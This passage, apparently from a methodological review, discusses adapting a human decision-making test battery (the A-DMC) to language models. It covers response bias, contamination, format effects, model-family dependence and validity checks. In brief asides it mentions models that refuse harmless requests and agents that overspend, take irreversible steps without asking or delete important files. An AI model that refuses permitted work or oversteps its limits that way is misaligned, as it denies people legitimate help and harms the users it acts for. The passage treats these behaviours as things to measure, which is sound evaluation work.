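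This is a strong defence of scored tasks, but a right answer doesn't prove that a model has the ability people use to reach it. Lin cites a test of false beliefs in which GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.5% to 0% when an object was on a box instead of in it. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) tested five models on decisions involving uncertainty, risk and changing rules, and found that they chose well but didn't learn as people do. Two test-takers with the same score may therefore do very differently on a new problem.

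People also infer more from a score than the test covers. For example, someone who passes a bar exam has usually learned not to invent court cases. Sühr and colleagues worry that news of AI passing the exam encourages misplaced trust, and mention three lawyers whom a judge penalised for citing cases an AI had made up.

Finally, a score can be useful even if it doesn't mean the same thing in models as in people. A hospital choosing a chatbot wants to know how often its advice will change with the wording. If a framing test predicts that, it doesn't matter whether the model has anything like a human reaction to losses. Even a preference for option "B" is worth measuring if the model will be used to choose from lists. But there must be evidence that the score predicts behaviour in models, and in Jung and colleagues' study, models that scored higher for sexism and racism tended to behave in less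 sexist and racist ways.

### Which objections apply to the A-DMC

People taking the A-DMC mostly make choices and estimates rather than describe themselves, so it is less exposed to the problems of self-description than a personality questionnaire is. But it is more exposed to response bias than this format suggests. The table shows how a program that ignored the content of the questions would score on each component.

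| Component | Answers that ignore the content | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Resistance to framing | The same rating every time | Perfect score |
| Resistance to sunk costs | Always 6 | Perfect score |
| Consistency in risk perception | Always 50% | Perfect score |
| Under/overconfidence | Always "true", with 50% confidence | Perfect score if half the statements are true |
| Recognizing social norms | The same estimate every time | No valid score, because the estimates have no order |
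| Applying decision rules | Always the same DVD player | About 20% if the right answers are evenly spread |

Five of the models that Meyer and colleagues tested gave the same number throughout the personality questionnaire, so this could happen. Milder bias affects the components differently. A model that adds one point to every rating keeps the same framing score, unless it reaches the end of the scale, because that score depends only on the gap between two ratings. Its sunk cost score rises by one point, because that score is the average rating. The sunk cost questions therefore need a check for response bias more than the rest of the battery does. A high alpha for models' answers to them would be suspicious, since the alpha was only about 0.55 in adults.

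The objection about populations applies to questions that assume a human life. The risk component has questions about the test-taker's own chance of having a car accident or moving to another state, and the norms component has questions about people the test-taker's age. A model has to imagine a person to answer them. That may not matter much for risk perception, which is scored only on whether the probabilities are consistent with each other. It matters more for social norms, because the right answers come from the responses of the people who took the test, and a tester would have to decide whose norms a model ought to know.

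The remaining questions may be too easy for models. Strong models can probably judge correctly whether alcohol causes dehydration and find the highest average in a small table. A model that gets every statement right with 99% confidence scores 0.99 for calibration, but that score is weak evidence of how well it would recognise its own mistakes on harder questions.

If every model also got full marks for applying decision rules, scores on that component wouldn't vary, so they couldn't correlate with anything. That component dominates the battery's general factor in people, so the human factor structure couldn't reappear in models even if they had a general decision-making ability.

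No published study seems to give the full A-DMC to language models or to test a similar decision battery for measurement invariance between people and models. The experiments on framing, abstention and deferral each tested one or two abilities. Meyer and colleagues' analysis of the risk measures comes closest to an invariance test, but those measures mostly concern how much risk a respondent accepts rather than how well the respondent decides. Their method also compares trait with bias within each group, whereas a full test would estimate every item's intercept and loading for people and for models and check whether they match.

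A full test would also need a large sample of models. Parker and colleagues' study of the adult A-DMC at age 30 included 214 people. A researcher could find 214 models, but many would be versions of one another and wouldn't count as independent. Without such a test, a model's component scores can still describe how it answered, but its overall score shouldn't be compared with a person's.

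## Adapting a human judgment battery for models

A tester who only wants to compare models with one another can rewrite the A-DMC's questions, add new ones and change the scoring, but then has to show with new evidence that the new scores are useful.

### Rebuilding the six components

A model that answers 3 to every framing question gets a perfect score, so the battery also needs questions that should get different answers. In the pesticide problem, the safe option and the gamble both save 600 animals on average. A tester could add a poor gamble, with a 75% chance of saving 500 animals, and a good one, with a 75% chance of saving 1,100, and present each in both wordings. The table shows how three imaginary models might answer on a scale from 1 (definitely the safe option) to 6 (definitely the gamble).

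| Model | Poor gamble, "saved" | Poor gamble, "lost" | Good gamble, "saved" | Good gamble, "lost" | Shift with wording | Shift with facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Follows the facts | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Follows both | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 2 |

Testers should report how much a model's answers shift with the wording and how much they shift with the facts, because a small shift with wording is only good if the model also responds to the facts. Safety researchers had the same problem with refusals. A model that refuses every request passes a test of refusing harmful ones, so they built separate tests of whether models refuse harmless requests. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) found that models that did better on one kind of test tended to do worse on the other. Similarly, the models that resist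 framing best might respond least to new facts.

The sunk cost questions have a similar flaw, because stopping is always the right answer. Suppose a company has already spent £200,000 on software that would bring in £60,000 once finished. The company should continue if finishing it would cost £40,000, but stop if it would cost £80,000. A tester could ask both questions again with only £10,000 already spent. Good advice would change with the future cost but not with the past spending. The tester should specify that the future cost is certain, because the £200,000 already spent might otherwise suggest that the project will go over budget. The highest rating, 6, should mean "continue" on half the questions, to expose a preference for high numbers. For the question about being too full for dessert, the model should be asked to advise a person in that situation.

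Applying decision rules is probably too easy for strong models. Bigger tables and more complicated rules would make it harder, but also more like a test of general reasoning, which it already resembles when people take it. Making the model choose the rule might be better. For example, one customer might say that she keeps her electronics for ten years and hates repairs, and another that he only cares about picture quality. The model would have to work out which features matter to each. This is a different skill from the original, but closer to giving advice.

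The risk questions should be about an imaginary person, such as a 40-year-old in Ohio who drives 12,000 miles a year, instead of the model itself. They also need to catch a model that always answers 50%, which the A-DMC's rules count as consistent. If the risk is the same every year and the years are independent, a yearly risk of *p* gives a five-year risk of:

1 − (1 − p)⁵

A yearly risk of 10% gives a five-year risk of 41%, and a yearly risk of 50% gives 97%. Checking the size of the increase would therefore expose the constant answer, though the check needs some margin because real risks vary. A tester could also ask about someone who drives only 1,000 miles a year and check that the estimate falls.

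For social norms, the tester has to replace "people your age" with a specific population, such as Canadians in their thirties. The right answers should come from a new survey that was not in the model's training data. The tester doesn't need to ask whether the model itself thinks stealing is sometimes OK, because the norm no longer comes from the test-takers' own opinions. Asking about two populations that disagree would catch a model that gives the same estimates for everybody.

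The main problem with the confidence component is that models know too much. If a model gets 33 of the 34 statements right with an average confidence of 99%, the gap between its confidence and its accuracy is about 2 percentage points. One more mistake would lower its accuracy by 3 points, so the score depends mostly on luck with one or two statements. A better version would have hundreds of questions at several levels of difficulty and would score resolution as well as calibration. But testers shouldn't build it from questions that the same models have already got wrong, because that would remove the confident answers that were right and make even a well-calibrated model look overconfident.

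The A-DMC has no components for perspective-taking, abstention or deferral, so a battery for models would need new ones. A higher score on these components shouldn't simply mean that a model shows more of the behaviour. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) models tendencies such as risk aversion with an "ideal band" for each question. A model with too much or too little of the tendency falls outside the band and is likely to fail. A model that always defers, for example, falls outside the band on easy questions.

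The battery may not need to test for every human bias. Johnson and colleagues note that many human biases may be side effects of saving mental effort, and that AI may have more computing power to spare. Other biases, such as the bias towards answering "no", can be much stronger in models than in people, so the battery should include questions for them.

### Giving the battery to a model

Models may have seen published questions in training, so testers need unpublished ones that are equally difficult. For *STEER-ME*, a test of economic reasoning, Raman, Lundy and colleagues (2025) wrote question templates by hand, with blanks for the numbers. A language model rewrote each template for up to ten subjects, such as medicine or sport, and five perspectives, such as the first person. The researchers then checked the new templates by hand, and software filled in the numbers. New numbers prevent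 a model from reciting a memorized answer, but a developer could still train it on the type of problem, so testers should keep some templates secret.

Using two equivalent sets of questions also checks reliability, because both sets should rank models similarly. Some questions should have no answer options, since Raman and colleagues found that models often worked backwards from the options instead of solving the problem.

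The two versions of a question should be in separate conversations. The A-DMC puts other tasks between them so that people are less likely to remember their first answer, but a model can reread everything in its conversation. If it gave a 10% chance of an accident, it could use that answer to calculate the chance of no accident by subtraction. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, put each question to each model 30 times, always in a new conversation, and averaged the answers. Averaging reduces random variation, and using new conversations prevents earlier answers from influencing later ones. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* describes giving every model the questions in the same order. That treats the models equally, but if earlier answers remain in the conversation,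 repeating the test won't reveal whether the order affected the results.

Instructions and tools also have to stay the same. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) found that success on coding tasks depends on both the model and its scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and organises its work. A model with a calculator and a search engine may pass questions it would fail alone, so the score reflects the model and its tools together. Lin recommends recording the exact prompts, settings, model version and date, because providers sometimes update models without announcing it.

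### Separating the ability from the format

A model might do well on both the framing and the sunk cost questions because it has good judgment, or because it handles six-point scales well. To separate these explanations, psychologists measure several traits, each by several methods, and compare the correlations in a multitrait-multimethod matrix, which Campbell and Fiske introduced in 1959. The table gives hypothetical results for two abilities, each measured by ratings on a scale and by written advice that people score.

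| | Framing, ratings | Sunk costs, ratings | Framing, advice | Sunk costs, advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing, ratings | 1 | | | |
| Sunk costs, ratings | 0.25 | 1 | | |
| Framing, advice | 0.60 | 0.10 | 1 | |
| Sunk costs, advice | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 1 |

These results would be encouraging because scores for the same ability agree across formats (0.60 and 0.55) much more than scores for different abilities agree within a format (0.25 and 0.20). If the pattern were reversed, the battery would mostly be measuring how well models handle each format.

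Real benchmarks often have this problem. Desai and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the resulting rankings. Among tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared subject did (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). Whether another language model had graded the answers mattered most.

They also found that models' accuracy rankings on BBQ, a widely used test of social bias, were closer to their rankings on the reasoning tests than to those on other bias tests. In one BBQ question, Maria and John often go to the gym, and the model has to say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell, but a model might say "John" because it reasons poorly rather than because it is prejudiced. A sunk cost question could likewise measure reasoning ability rather than sunk cost bias.

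Contreras had models rate statements about their own behaviour and choose what they would do in short scenarios designed to measure the same tendencies. The models' rankings on the two formats were unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.07.

*Coordinates of Capability* (2026) proposes a matrix for language models in which the methods are a direct question, a paraphrase, a translation and a question the model answers in an assigned role. These variations are useful but could all share the same answer format. A battery should also include methods that differ more, such as choosing from a list, writing advice and acting in a simulation.

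### Testing whether the battery adds anything

Suppose a tester has 35 models and a good measure of how well each one advises people, and forecasting skill alone explains 50% of the variation in advice quality. If adding the battery raises this to 52%, the battery explains only 4% of what forecasting left unexplained, which hardly justifies hours of testing. If adding it raises the figure to 65%, the battery explains 30% of the remainder and measures something important that forecasting tests don't.

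Before believing either result, the tester should consider how much a useless battery would add, since any new set of numbers will fit some of the variation by luck. With 35 models, one column of random numbers would raise the figure from 50% to 51.5% on average, so a rise to 52% is close to what noise would produce. Six random columns, one for each component, would raise it to about 59%. The table uses the standard test for adding predictors to show how often useless scores would do at least as well as the battery.

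| Variation explained with the battery | Chance with one useless overall score | Chance with six useless component scores |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | 26% | 98% |
| 65% | Less than 0.1% | 11% |

A rise to 65% would be strong evidence if the tester used a single overall score, but not if they used six separate ones. Separate scores are more informative, though, when the components measure different skills. The tester could choose one or two components in advance, or find more models to test.

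A safer method is to fit the prediction on some models and test it on others. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) did this for agents, holding out each of six models in turn and predicting it from the other five. The baseline included a general benchmark score and features of the task. Adding measures of specific capabilities produced only small changes and no reliable improvement, though six models are too few to rule out an improvement.

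Romero-Alvarado and colleagues had slightly better results with a related problem. They predicted which exam questions each of 12 models would get right, first from the abilities each question required, then also from how much it depended on tendencies such as risk aversion. They scored the predictions by the chance that a randomly chosen right answer ranked above a randomly chosen wrong one. Including the tendencies raised this chance by 0.019 on benchmarks the predictor hadn't seen, and by an insignificant 0.0015 on new questions from benchmarks it had seen. This suggests that tendencies matter, but the result concerns differences between questions, not between models.

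### Related models and general ability

The calculation above treats the 35 models as independent, which they almost certainly aren't. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025) lists 143 models in the Qwen-2.5-7B family alone. Many came from training an existing model further or from averaging several models. Related models share strengths and weaknesses, so a second model from the same family adds less evidence than an unrelated one would.

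If the 35 models come from seven families of five, and scores within a family correlate at 0.6, the usual correction gives:

35 / (1 + (5 − 1) × 0.6) ≈ 10

The correction is designed for averages, so it is only a rough guide here. But with ten independent models, adding a single score would produce even a rise from 50% to 65% by chance about 13% of the time.

Testing the same models again doesn't increase the number of models in the sample. Contreras collected more than 250,000 answers but treated them as evidence about 25 models. Desai and colleagues estimated their uncertainty by resampling whole families instead of individual models. A tester who holds back models to check a prediction should likewise hold back whole families.

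Models also differ in general ability, which can make a useless battery look valuable. Suppose battery scores correlate at 0.6 with advice quality. General ability would produce that correlation by itself if it correlated at 0.8 with battery scores and 0.75 with advice quality, since 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. The battery would then add nothing for a company that already knew the models' general benchmark scores. The baseline in the worked example should therefore include general ability as well as forecasting skill.

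In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) shows how strong such a baseline can be. The study covered four "economic" benchmarks, meant to resemble paid professional work, and eight others. A simple average of the other benchmarks explained, on average, 77% of the variation in each economic one. Using three separate factors instead raised this to 81%. The gain was statistically significant, but it disappeared with some prediction methods and was no smaller for the non-economic benchmarks, so it isn't evidence that the economic ones measure something special.

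Zhu also found that a model's release date accounted for about half the variation in the main factor. Newer models tend to do better on everything, so testers should compare models released at about the same time or adjust for the date.

### What counts as an outcome for a model

An adapted battery needs an outcome to predict. People who take the A-DMC can report whether they have been evicted or gone bankrupt, but models have no such life outcomes. The closest equivalent is their record on tasks. In *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026) started from records of 345,667 agent runs and measured traits from what models did, after removing the effects of the task and the software around the model. Models that planned more tended to succeed more often. Scores on personality questionnaires had almost no relationship with the behavioural traits (an average absolute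 correlation of 0.11).

A tester could use similar records to validate a battery, but should take the outcomes from tasks that don't resemble the battery's questions. Task completion would be a poor outcome to use because it depends heavily on general ability. Better outcomes would include whether an agent overspent, continued with a failing plan, or took an irreversible step without asking.

Serious mistakes may be rare, so a test may need many runs to find them. If an agent deletes important files in one run out of 200, a tester who watches 100 runs has a 61% chance of never seeing it happen. The tester should also decide beforehand what counts as a good result. Otherwise, a model in the battery-company simulation could lose points just for preferring profit now to growth later.

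Expert review is a better outcome measure for advice. Doctors or financial advisers could rate models' answers without knowing which model wrote them or how it scored on the battery. But their ratings have to be reliable. Contreras had 151 people rate samples of models' behaviour, and the reliability of the resulting scores was between 0.31 and 0.62. Apart from luck, no test can explain more than 31% to 62% of the variation in scores like these, so a battery could not reach the 65% in the example. Collecting more ratings would help. By the standard formula, doubling their number raises a reliability of 0.5 to 0.67.

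Using language models in place of human experts saves money, but it could make a bad battery look good. On one of Contreras's scales, which covers how helpful and adaptable a model is, models' self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with ratings by other language models but only 0.18 with ratings by people.

### What existing batteries have validated

The closest existing equivalent to an A-DMC for models is probably *STEER* (Raman, Amouyal and colleagues, 2024), the predecessor of STEER-ME. It lists 64 "elements of economic rationality" and provides questions for 49 of them. The elements include ignoring sunk costs, using Bayes' rule and knowing that the chances of an event happening and not happening add up to 100%. GPT-4 Turbo wrote 24,500 multiple-choice questions from templates, and the researchers tested 14 models.

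Two people checked a tenth of the questions and judged 98.5% of those valid. This is good evidence that the questions are well written, but not that the sunk cost questions measure anything separate from general ability, or that models with high scores make better decisions in practice. Scores rose strongly with model size, and models with fewer than 40 billion parameters couldn't reliably beat guessing, so a total score may mostly reflect general ability.

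Some of STEER's right answers also depend on a debatable standard. When the basic principles of rational choice didn't settle a question, Raman and colleagues assumed that a rational agent cares only about the average amount of money it will get. By that standard, Dina should have staked everything she had on each 60% bet. The researchers say they chose this standard for simplicity and don't think it is right in every situation.

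*Machine Psychometrics* (Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin, 2026) proposes a broader approach, a "Mindprint" that describes a model on eight dimensions, including calibration, resistance to suggestion and correct use of tools. It recommends many of the precautions above, such as varying the wording, repeating questions and reporting the model's settings. But the Mindprint is a plan for building tests, and each dimension still needs evidence. One of the eight, drift monitoring, checks whether the other seven change over time, so it is part of the testing procedure rather than a separate trait.

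A study can report "predictive validity" without testing a real outcome. *AI Psychometrics* (2026) reports a figure of 44% for GPT-4, but this measures how well some of the model's questionnaire answers predicted its answers about whether it would buy something. A habit of choosing high numbers could produce the same result.

Contreras's questionnaire has been checked the most thoroughly of these, but it failed the most important check, a comparison with people's ratings of the models' behaviour. It measures self-described tendencies, such as caution and wordiness, with questions written specifically for language models. Its five scales were highly reliable, at 0.93 or above, and the same five appeared when Contreras repeated the analysis on a second set of answers. But the average correlation between models' descriptions of themselves and people's ratings was only 0.09. Writing new questions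 for models therefore isn't enough to make a questionnaire valid, at least when it relies on models' descriptions of themselves.
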